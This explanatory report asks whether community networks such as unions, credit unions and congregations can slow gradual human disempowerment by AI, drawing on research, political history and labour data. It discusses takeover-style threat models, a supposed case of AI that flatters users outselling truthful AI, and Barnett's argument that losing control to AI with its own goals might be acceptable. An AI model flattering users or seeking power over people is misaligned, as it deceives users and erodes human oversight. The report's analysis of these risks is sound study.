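# Can Community Networks Slow the Gradual Loss of Human Control to AI?

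## What gradual disempowerment means and what counts as a community network

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Companies, ministries and broadcasters hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and each handover looks sensible to the people who decide on it. After enough handovers, people may no longer control these systems, even though no machine has seized power, as one does in the better-known kind of AI catastrophe.

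People who lost influence in earlier economic upheavals often organised. Trade unions, cooperatives, tenants' associations and friendly societies (clubs whose members paid into a common fund against sickness and burial costs) gave some influence to people who had little on their own. Could similar organisations slow a loss of influence to AI? One obvious difficulty is that much of the earlier groups' strength came from their members' ability to stop working, and AI may take over that work.

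### The argument in six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the idea its name in January 2025, and presented a version of it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as governments and markets serve human preferences fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
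2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to run at all.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes can drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue such rewards more effectively than people do.
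5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. Money buys political influence, for instance, and political influence shapes the rules for making more money.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

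The argument depends most on the difference between explicit control and the implicit pull of an institution's need for people. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, suing, complaining, or taking their business elsewhere. The implicit pull requires no deliberate effort. An army needs soldiers, so a general has to consider which orders they will carry out. A treasury needs taxpayers with incomes, so a finance minister has a reason to care about schools. A film studio needs writers, who put human concerns into scripts whether or not anyone tells them to. People rarely notice this pull because no large society has gone without it, though states that live on oil revenue come close.

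Explicit control also depends on implicit control. A boycott requires customers with money to withhold, which most people get from wages. An election result takes effect only if officials and police honour it.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. People who are relatively disempowered live well, perhaps better than ever, but have little influence over how their society is run. People who are absolutely disempowered can no longer secure even basic needs. Being only relatively disempowered doesn't protect people from the absolute kind. A pensioner who lives comfortably in a country where votes have no effect on the automated ministries is relatively disempowered, but if the pension stops and no employer or court will help, the disempowerment becomes absolute.

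Nobody knows how likely this is. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* noted in October 2026 that the theory includes neither a probability nor a timetable. The article also cited an April 2026 report from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working group that studied more than 20 companies. In the AI applications the group examined, workers spent more of their effort supervising automated systems and less of it operating processes by hand. This changed what people did at work, which is much less than a change in who controls the firm. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported, also in October 2026, that researchers who worry about the scenario think the time to prepare is now, and that one of them called it "a civilization-scale problem". In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially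 very important but acknowledges that people disagree about how serious it is and that it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

Some people doubt even that institutions serve people fairly well today. A 2026 forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, asks how anyone would measure this and suggests that the drift towards output at people's expense may have started long before AI. Much of this is compatible with the argument for gradual disempowerment, which requires only that things could get worse. One commenter on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the theory, observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and attributed this to those citizens being economically indispensable.

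Leverage is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose something by refusing. It takes organisation as well as dependence, meaning how much a government or firm would lose if ordinary people stopped working, paying or complying. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979 while running the country almost entirely on their forced labour. Its dependence on them was about as high as it can be, but this did not save them. The regime had destroyed nearly every organisation through which they could have acted on that dependence. AI directly threatens to reduce dependence, while what happens to people's organisations is a separate matter that they can partly influence.

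### Shifted burdens

Because the economy, culture and the state affect one another, fixing a problem in one can put extra strain on another. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this problem of shifted burdens with redistribution. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and wages collapse, so the state taxes the companies that own the AI and pays everybody an income. Living standards recover, but people who once had influence through both their jobs and their votes now have only their votes. Keeping the economy answerable to ordinary people then depends more on politics, even though the government has less reason to answer to them because it no longer needs their taxes.

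Kulveit pressed this point in the comments on Davidson's critique, which had suggested that governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to humans. Kulveit wrote that taxes and property rights both work only if a state enforces them, so the state becomes "a more load-bearing component of the system". Davidson asked why the state would bear more load than it does now, when it already bears all of it. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf gave the best short answer, which was that someone who loses their savings but can still work does not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may. Work is an outside option, meaning something to live on if a bargain fails, and a universal income replaces the wage but not that option.

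Organisations that are neither state nor firm are interesting because they can give people something to fall back on, such as a strike fund, a cooperative's farmland or a congregation's kitchen, that ministers and chief executives don't control through budgets or payrolls. A hostile government could still seize these resources, but seizure is conspicuous and takes more effort than leaving a payment out of next year's budget.

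*Gradual Disempowerment* says little about such organisations in its proposed remedies. According to EconoTimes' summary, it calls for measuring AI's share of the economy, how far large companies rely on AI for important decisions, how much culture AI produces and how much lawmakers and courts use it. It discusses requirements for human oversight, limits on AI autonomy in selected areas and taxes on AI revenue, but acknowledges that such measures could sacrifice value, invite evasion and work poorly without broad international adoption. It also calls for faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that would speak for individual people, and tools to help people cooperate and bargain collectively. The last proposal is the most relevant to community networks, but it leaves open who would use the tools. Most of the proposals are for legislators, regulators and researchers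 to carry out. Unions, churches and cooperatives have no heading of their own, which fits a wider complaint that the theory neglects collective action.

### Testing the definition

In this report, a community network is a lasting set of ties and organisations that its members run themselves and through which they act together or support one another. The term is narrower than civil society, which includes every voluntary organisation between the household and the state, even campaign groups whose supporters only donate.

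A trade union is the easiest case. Its members fund it, elect its officers and can stop work together. But the official unions of one-party states fail the test because the party picks their leaders. A union can also fail more subtly, when its officers negotiate for decades with little input from the members, who come to think of their dues as a kind of insurance premium. The union keeps its form while its members lose their part in running it. This hollowing out can happen to anything on the list.

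Whether a church counts as a community network depends on how it is governed. A Baptist congregation that hires and dismisses its own minister clearly qualifies. A Catholic parish does not choose its priest, so on a strict reading it does not qualify, but parishioners may fully control the food pantry and burial fund in the same building. It seems more sensible to count those parts, which provide much of a church's practical help, than to argue about whether the whole parish qualifies.

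A credit union is a bank owned by its depositors, who each have one vote. It counts as a community network even though it is a business that lends money at interest, because the definition depends on who governs an organisation. Government regulation doesn't disqualify it either, since inspecting a credit union's books is not the same as running it. Its weakness as a community network is that few depositors ever vote, and many could not say how their credit union differs from an ordinary bank.

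A group chat alone usually doesn't count as a community network. Neighbours who swap messages during a flood help one another, sometimes a great deal, but the chat has no treasury and no way to make binding decisions, and the company that owns the app can close it. If the same neighbours also meet, keep a list of who needs checking on, and do it again the next winter, they are a network that uses the chat as one of its tools.

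State-funded charities are the hardest case because they include many of the organisations people first associate with the word "community". A typical one has a board that appoints its own successors, a paid staff and a contract with a city council, but the people it helps have no vote. Such a charity belongs to civil society and may do excellent work, but it is not a community network. A charity that has voting members and takes a grant towards its costs is harder to classify. A practical test is whether it could publicly oppose the council and still exist the following year. If it couldn't, it offers no relief from a shifted burden, because its help comes indirectly from the state.

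Online platforms clearly do not count as community networks, because their users supply nearly everything of value on them but govern nothing. Wikipedia is an exception. Volunteers write the articles and make most of the rules, so its community of editors qualifies even though a foundation owns the servers and the name.

The definition includes harmful networks, such as a militia or a residents' association that exists to keep poorer people out of the neighbourhood. A network that meets the definition can also still be captured, meaning taken over by the powerful actors it exists to check.

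### What it would mean to slow the loss

"Slow" can refer to three different achievements, and a network may manage one without the others.

A community network may delay the loss of human control. A union contract that keeps people in charge of a process for eight more years counts as a delay, even if automation then proceeds as it would have. The value of the delay depends on what people do with those years. Delay is also hard to prove, because nobody knows when the loss would have happened otherwise.

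A community network may limit how much power people lose. People who have little say over the economy but own their homes and share in a cooperative that feeds them have lost power only in relative terms, because the network helps them meet their basic needs.

Or it may keep the loss reversible, so that people could take a function back if they regret giving it up. That requires some people who still know how to do the work, laws that still allow them to do it, and an organisation able to make the decision. A hospital that automates diagnosis but keeps its doctors practising it can reverse the decision for a while, until the skill dies out.

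These aims can conflict. A settlement that guarantees every current worker a job until retirement, but lets the employer stop hiring, delays and limits the loss for the union's present members. In thirty years, though, the union and the trade will be gone, with nobody left who remembers them, and the loss will no longer be reversible. A generous state income can likewise delay and limit the loss across a whole country while making it irreversible.

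### Whether everyone would lose power

Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, finds it plausible that AI could strip most people of influence, but he doubts that everyone would lose it if AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people it works for want. He argues that wages may disappear, but income from capital will still go to its human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition could push those down to the cost of running the systems, because computing power is quick to build. People with money would still decide which culture sells. In politics, he cannot see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose power. They number in the dozens, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they could strike a deal with one another. He guesses that a future in which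 all humans lose power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replies that he expects the AI systems inside an institution to serve the institution, and he thinks the person nominally in charge of a large state or corporation is often more its servant than its master. He gives the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from a line of bodies that began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Kings then had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds, whereas the present king only lends his title. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly and gradually, since Charles I was executed and his son James II was deposed. The objection is sound, and it has some bearing on community networks because organised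 opponents took power from both kings.

Kulveit answered that Davidson treats people's preferences as given, even though culture largely forms them. Anonymous accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for small payments can shape American right-wing debate on Twitter, and even what Elon Musk thinks, despite a wealth gap of more than ten million to one. Davidson countered that humans would still own the AI that makes the culture. One of Kulveit's co-authors described how powerful people might knowingly give up control by accepting a century of wealth and power on the understanding that their AI takes over afterwards, with each such deal adding to the pressure on the rest. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that humans could lose control even if every AI faithfully followed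 its operator's goals.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. In this scenario, AI that flatters its users outsells AI that tells them the truth, and people who see the danger stay out of the AI business on principle, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. He found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power by humans or machines.

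The two sides differ less than they seem to about what could happen to a nurse or a bus driver. Both describe a path on which people without capital or high office lose their influence, and Davidson grants that it could happen without anybody plotting it. The dispute does matter for what a community network could do. If a few hundred people stay in charge, the network has somebody to bargain with or shame, but those people also have a motive to break it up. If nobody is really in charge, a strike committee may find that the official it is negotiating with has no power to concede anything.

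Davidson also argues that a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it much better once it is under way and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is reasonable for laws, which a parliament can pass quickly when it wants to, but much less so for unions or credit unions. These take years to build, and people build them from wages and working relationships that may be gone by the time the need is clear.

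### Whether a peaceful loss would be bad

Davidson suspects that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could turn out well, because human rulers are often selfish and incompetent. Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI, went further in January 2025, in the comments on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the forum post that announced the theory. He compared humans to aristocrats, who lost their dominance as a class through industrialisation but did not necessarily live worse as individuals, while most other people came to live better. Humans might similarly lose relative power to AI systems with goals of their own and still gain by trading with them. The AI systems' interests may also count morally, in which case an outcome that suits them has value too.

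Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what humans would have to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, such as land, businesses and investments, and could live on it as retirees do now. Barnett said the law would protect that property, just as it already protects each individual from the combined strength of everyone else. Turner objected that chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their forests, and that if AI earns a better return on capital than humans do, it will end up owning the capital.

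The researchers who proposed the theory did not answer Barnett in that exchange. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the same possibility in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and judged that a good future without human control is possible but very hard to achieve, especially if people lose control by accident.

Barnett's case covers only relative disempowerment, but within that limit it deserves to be taken seriously. People have often accepted less power in return for more comfort, and not always foolishly. The comparison with retirees is its weak point. Retirees today vote in large numbers and live under laws that working people wrote, with courts and police that working people staff. Barnett assumes that people would still be protected once those conditions were gone. Aristocrats are an uneven precedent as well. In Britain many kept their estates for generations, but in Russia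 after 1917 they lost their land and often their lives. So even somebody who would welcome the future Barnett describes has reason to ask who would enforce its property rights, and what people could do if enforcement stopped.

Community networks might help slow the loss of human control to AI in six ways. Their members can bargain with employers and governments, refuse to work or comply, and veto projects where they live. They can also support one another materially when they lose income, own some of the automated production, and work out together what is happening to them and what to do about it.

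## How automation reduces people's bargaining power

Bargaining and refusal work only if the other side would rather give something up than go without people's cooperation. Governments and employers have often needed cooperation that much over the past two centuries, though scholars disagree about how many of their concessions this need explains.

### Why rulers and employers gave way

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared an uprising. It quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform bill in 1831. Grey told parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did, and that "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution." Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832. The next act, in 1867, followed a sharp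 economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites who feared revolution extended the vote, though handing out money would have cost them less, because they couldn't credibly promise to keep paying. In their account, the poor can threaten a revolution only now and then, for instance in a slump. While the threat lasts, the rich can tax themselves and share out the proceeds, but everyone knows the payments will stop once it passes, so a promise of future payments may not prevent a revolt. The vote is a firmer commitment because it lets the poor set taxes even when they can't threaten revolution. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

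Oddly, the theory implies that the rich can keep political control if poor people are organised well enough to threaten them most of the time, because the rich then have to keep paying, which makes their promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got an early welfare state but no real parliamentary democracy until 1919. A strong network can apparently win its members good benefits without winning them lasting political power.

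In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war led European rulers to make concessions to their populations. He compared these rulers to racketeers, who charge for protection against dangers that they partly create. To fight their wars, rulers had to extract men, food and money from the population. When people resisted vigorously, rulers offered guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which then limited what rulers could do. States that later got their weapons and military training from a foreign patron did not have to strike the same bargains, and their armies came to overshadow every other organisation. Tilly presented this as a way of thinking about the past and admitted that the essay contained very little evidence.

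In Tilly's account, rulers needed things that their subjects could withhold, while in Acemoglu and Robinson's, elites mainly needed the poor not to revolt. Automation could weaken both kinds of dependence by giving rulers other sources of labour and income and by making revolts easier to put down.

When employers give way to a strike, it is usually because the strike stops sales and replacements take time to find and train. Much of a union's strength comes from that delay.

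### How much pressure explains

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) checked such theories against 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. Averaged across eight definitions of democratisation, the theory that elites share power to prevent a revolution fitted about 5% of cases, as did the theory that they share it to motivate people to fight. Together, five theories in which rulers deliberately choose democracy covered only 29%. In 74% of cases, the rulers made at least one serious mistake that weakened their hold on power. Chile's Augusto Pinochet, for example, called a referendum that he expected to win but lost.

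The 5% figure comes from a demanding test, in which a reform fit the theory only if it followed economic protest, brought the poor into politics, increased redistribution and calmed the protesters. Treisman found that unrest was common before democratisation even where the other conditions were not met. Many of the mistakes also involved underestimating the opposition, and a ruler can lose power that way only if there is an opposition. So organised people may matter less for the bargains they force than for being ready when a ruler makes a mistake. If AI advisers help rulers make fewer mistakes, democratisation through such mistakes could become rarer too.

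Pressure appears more important in narrower studies. In the Swing riots of 1830, English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 constituencies and found that voters who had seen the violence up close were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied that year's reform vote in the House of Commons. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role, and that some members backed reform out of political expedience. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but rural violence had none.

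The evidence on soldiers is similarly mixed. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) found that countries with conscription were more likely to give more men the vote, but only during wars, when the conscripts were risking their lives. Conscription had no effect on other democratic reforms.

Governments' need for soldiers has already fallen once. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. Modern weapons also help a small loyal force to hold off a large crowd. Hariri and Wingender, in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, estimated that, at the same income per head, autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to democratise as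 less well-armed ones. However, most Western European countries ended conscription after the Cold War and kept their elections, though their governments still needed people as taxpayers and workers.

### A simple model of leverage

The model below is an illustration, with invented numbers. A powerful side concedes when the concession costs less than the loss it expects from refusing, and also less than replacing or repressing the people who make the demand. The expected loss is:

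Expected loss = V × h × s × p

Here V is the value of the output at stake, h is the share of that output that depends on human work, s is the share of people who join the refusal, and p is the chance that they hold out. Networks raise s by convincing people that others will join, and raise p by providing strike funds and food. Automation lowers h and the cost of replacement.

Suppose that replacement and repression are impossible, the output is worth 100 and the concession costs 10. In a weak network, half the people join and they have a 50% chance of holding out. The expected loss is 25 × h, which exceeds the cost of the concession only while h is above 0.40. In a strong network, 80% join and they have an 80% chance of holding out. The expected loss is 64 × h, so the network keeps its leverage until h falls below about 0.16. The table shows how long each network keeps its leverage if h starts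 at 1.

| Network | Leverage ends when h falls below | Years until then if h falls by 0.05 a year | Years until then if h falls by 0.20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (s = p = 0.5) | 0.40 | 12 | 3 |
| Strong (s = p = 0.8) | about 0.16 | about 17 | about 4 |

The stronger network gives people about five more years if automation is slow, but if automation is fast it gives them just over one year, which may be less time than a union needs to negotiate a contract.

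A group that can no longer win 10 can still ask for less. The strong network can always win about two and a half times as much as the weak one. Both amounts shrink as h falls, but more slowly if AI also makes the economy larger. If output triples while h halves, people can stop more production than before.

The result is worse for workers if the employer can replace them. If machines can do the work for 8, the employer will not pay 10, however many people join the network and however long they hold out. Recruiting more members raises s but does not change the cost of replacement. To win 10, the network has to make replacement more expensive, perhaps through a contract clause that restricts automation, a law, or customers who refuse to buy from the firm.

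The model omits elections, in which people can vote out a government that has no use for their labour. It also omits moral restraint, although Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changing values, since the suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution. Finally, it omits competition among elites. In 1866 the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill, and a year later he passed a more radical one, partly so that his own side could shape the terms. Competing AI companies and governments might likewise look for allies among the public.

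The model also represents people as a single bloc, although some small groups may stay indispensable for much longer than everyone else. The electricians who keep data centres running, for example, could all strike for months. But because they are few, an employer could settle with them generously and cheaply while conceding nothing to anyone else. Whether the electricians used their position to help other people would depend on their union's ties to those people.

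### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) describe what might happen as h approaches zero. They argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they affect who stays in power, through votes or threats of revolt. Silicon Valley technology companies, for example, offered their staff free meals and did their laundry because they were competing for scarce skills. If AI brings in the money instead, the first reason disappears and investing in people is no longer profitable. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that afflicts many states with large incomes from oil or minerals.

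Drago and Laine expect automation to spread upward through office-based companies, starting with the most junior jobs. If an AI system could do a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs, most firms would at first hire fewer graduates rather than dismiss anyone. They would then use a recession or a bad quarter as the occasion for layoffs, and repeat this one level higher as the systems improved. Competitors would put pressure on firms that held back. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, sceptical managers and union pressure could all slow the process.

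A common objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. The Intelligence Curse answers that someone would still have to pay for the schools. Parents without wages could not, and a state that had no use for educated workers would have no financial reason to. This answer addresses the second reason for caring about people only briefly. Voters could insist on schools even if schools earned the state nothing, and the state could pay for them by taxing AI companies. Drago and Laine expect such taxes to become a major source of revenue, but they fear that a country that spent the money on its people would fall behind rivals that spent it on AI. They also think democratic institutions can break the curse if they are strong enough beforehand, as Norway's were before it found oil.

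They suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% across the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. If governments came to rely on a few AI companies for revenue, as some states rely on oil, they would have less reason to worry about citizens' earnings.

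Governments would also have more reason to worry about AI companies. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* summarises the Oxford political economist Jean-Paul Carvalho's argument that, as income tax receipts shrank, the firms that controlled AI would gain leverage over public revenue as well as production. A country that depended on foreign AI could suffer even if its supplier only provided slightly worse models, and it might never identify the cause. One remedy Carvalho mentions is German co-determination, which gives workers' representatives seats on company boards, where they could take part in decisions about automation while firms still need workers.

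### Elites who need nobody's cooperation

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, is more concerned with what the powerful could do than with what they would stop paying for. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon needs many people to go along with it. This limits how extreme a project can be, because people refuse some orders, have particular skills and are hard to manage in large groups. With enough capable AI systems, a small group could carry out plans that most people would find abhorrent.

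The same change would strengthen the link between wealth and power. A billionaire today cannot turn money into unlimited labour, because suitable workers are scarce and it takes decades to raise new ones. Copying an AI system takes only computing power. Labour is also an unusual source of bargaining power because nobody can simply confiscate it. A government can imprison a worker, but it can't take the worker's skill and use it elsewhere. If AI made that skill worthless, most people would have nothing comparable to bargain with.

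AI could also make it easier or harder for people to organise. Hadshar thinks good tools might let a majority coordinate much faster and push for its own interests, which would raise s in the model. But a group planning a coup could use the same tools, and cheap surveillance could lower both s and p by identifying organisers early.

### Jobs that carry no strike power

People may lose their leverage even without mass unemployment. The economist Alex Imas expects automation to move jobs into a "relational sector" where customers value human contact, which includes therapists, teachers, personal chefs, craft brewers and live performers. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, accepts this forecast for the sake of argument, but argues that a government would not need to respond if such workers went on strike, even if every podcaster in the world stopped work.

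Borretti's rule is that a group has power if it can coordinate and has either weapons or work that others need. Medieval peasants grew the food, but they were poor, scattered and illiterate, so they could rarely act together. Factory workers in industrial cities had both essential work and the means to organise. After automation, people might be in constant contact and have jobs they enjoyed, yet be unable to stop anything important. In the model's terms, there could be full employment while h was close to zero.

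The argument is weaker for some jobs on Imas's list than for others. A nurses' strike can endanger lives, but it puts pressure on a government mainly through voters who care about the patients. A childcare strike can disrupt a whole city by keeping parents home from work, but that matters less to employers if they no longer need those parents. Strikes in many service jobs similarly get their power from disrupting other people's work.

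Borretti also considers a fact that seems to count against this argument, which is that rich countries have moved most of their employment into services without becoming more authoritarian. One reply is that the material part of the economy remains essential however few people work in it. Services make up about 80% of France's economy, yet strikes in the remainder can paralyse the country, and office workers benefit from the power that lorry drivers and dockers hold. Borretti dislikes this reply because it is hard to test, since democracies might look healthy until machines took over the last essential physical jobs. The reply does suggest that total employment is a poor warning sign, and that people should watch the jobs whose workers could halt the rest of the economy by striking.

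### Whether votes and property can outlast economic need

Barnett's retirees are a counterexample to this argument, since governments court them although most do no paid work. Borretti thinks this kind of institutional inertia is the most likely reason the argument could be wrong. People with jobs and people with guns both prefer order to chaos, so they keep honouring arrangements that nobody strictly needs, and they might do so long enough for society to get through a dangerous period.

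Acemoglu and Robinson give a further reason for hope. In their model, they assume that nobody takes the vote back once elites have granted it, because people are harder to exclude after they have formed parties. A ruler can withhold the vote by doing nothing, but abolishing it means acting openly against millions of people who already have it. Young democracies have less of this protection. France introduced universal male suffrage after the 1848 revolution, but restrictions in 1850 removed 2.8 million men from the rolls, and a coup followed in 1851.

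Their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, argues that elites create democracy when repression is expensive and the public can't trust their promises. Automated police and soldiers would make repression cheaper, so by this theory they could put people's right to vote at risk.

Hadshar describes how elections could lose their importance in countries like the United States, without expecting those countries to abolish them. In this scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering better state payments, and voters are content because they are growing richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This is relative disempowerment, and the payments last only as long as the oligarchs find it worthwhile to allow them.

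Property might protect people in a similar way to votes. Wealthy owners have a reason to defend small savers' property rights, since a government that seizes pensions could seize companies next. But this protection is incomplete. Nazi Germany took the homes and businesses of Jewish citizens while it continued to protect the property of other Germans. Property rights also do little for people who own almost nothing, and most people acquire property through wages.

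If people are going to lose their bargaining power, the kind of concession they win now matters more than its size. Workers who win a pay rise this year may need bargaining power next year to keep it, whereas an ownership stake, a board seat or a legal right to human review is harder to take away, provided that courts and enough organised people remain to defend it.

### How far dependence had fallen by late 2026

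The clearest change is in what AI can do. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

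This rise is very fast, but it mostly concerns the cost of replacement. The best agent still fell short on more than half the projects, and the index leaves out jobs that must be done in person, such as driving a lorry. Better performance on separate tasks may also raise a firm's output less than it seems to. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A plausible reason is that the steps people still carry out delay the rest. In that case, h is higher than the number of automated tasks would suggest.

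Workers' share of income has fallen too. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, International Business Times, December 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half. AI may have contributed, but the share was already falling before generative AI existed.

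The labour share also measures how income is divided, not how much production people could stop. A docker's wages are tiny compared with the value of the cargo a strike could hold up, so workers can have considerable strike power even when the labour share is low. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour of human work should be climbing steeply. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, put it only 2.1% above the year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

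Employment figures suggest trouble for young people more than for workers in general. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount. Canadian evidence counts against a strong effect. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad sign that AI had cut hiring substantially, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to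 AI.

The American and French results resemble the first stage that Drago and Laine describe, in which firms hire fewer beginners but keep their existing staff. Other causes, such as a weak market for new graduates, could produce the same pattern. If AI is responsible, unions have little to strike over, because a firm can leave junior posts empty without dismissing anyone.

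## What oil states show about governments that need their people less

Oil-funded governments are the closest historical test of how a state behaves when it can fund itself without its people's labour. An oilfield employs few people relative to the money it earns, and most of the buyers are abroad. If rulers listen to their people because they need them, these governments should listen less than others do.

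Political scientists call such countries rentier states, after "rent", the economists' word for income from owning something scarce. Their governments collect this income directly, mostly from foreigners, and need little tax or labour from their own people. According to *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Libya.

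### How oil money can protect a ruler

A government that sells oil can tax people lightly or not at all, and people who pay no taxes have less reason to ask where the money went. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that supports this on a small scale. A treatment about taxation led villagers to monitor their officials more closely, while a treatment about windfall income did not. But the political scientist John Waterbury argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts that did not turn into pressure for democracy.

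The government also hands out benefits, which give people something to lose. *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova, 2017) cites a World Bank estimate that up to 80% of Gulf citizens worked in the public sector in the 1990s. Many of these jobs involve little work. *The Wages of Oil*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Michael Herb, recounts stories people tell in Kuwait of new employees who arrived to find neither a task nor a desk. Kuwait's parliament first investigated the problem in 1963.

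Oil states spend some of the money on security forces, in case the benefits don't keep people quiet. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

People's organisations can lose their purpose or their independence. A sickness fund has little to do once the state pays for hospitals, and merchants who live on government contracts are unlikely to oppose the government. Scholars disagree about whether rulers intend this. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and created others to serve their own aims. Ruth First saw no consistent policy in Libya against an independent business class, although the state's ventures left such a class little room to grow.

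Ross tested these steps by adding a measure of each to a statistical model of democracy, to see how much of oil's apparent effect each accounted for. Reliance on taxes accounted for 17%, government spending for 7% and military spending for 6%. Ross had no good data on associations, so he used the government's share of the economy as a rough substitute, and it accounted for none of the effect. The claim that matters most for community networks, that oil money weakens associations, therefore rests mainly on case studies.

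### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross's model covered 113 states between 1971 and 1997, each rated from 0 to 10 for democracy. It allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's score five years earlier. A country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995 lost about 1.5 points because of oil. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of its income goes to private sellers.

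Oil appeared to do more harm in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head, the model predicted that a new oilfield earning $10 billion a year would lower its score by 0.93 points. At $8,000 a head, the predicted drop was 0.16 points.

These results depend heavily on comparisons between countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in much more than oil. One remedy, called fixed effects, is to compare each country with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he used this method.

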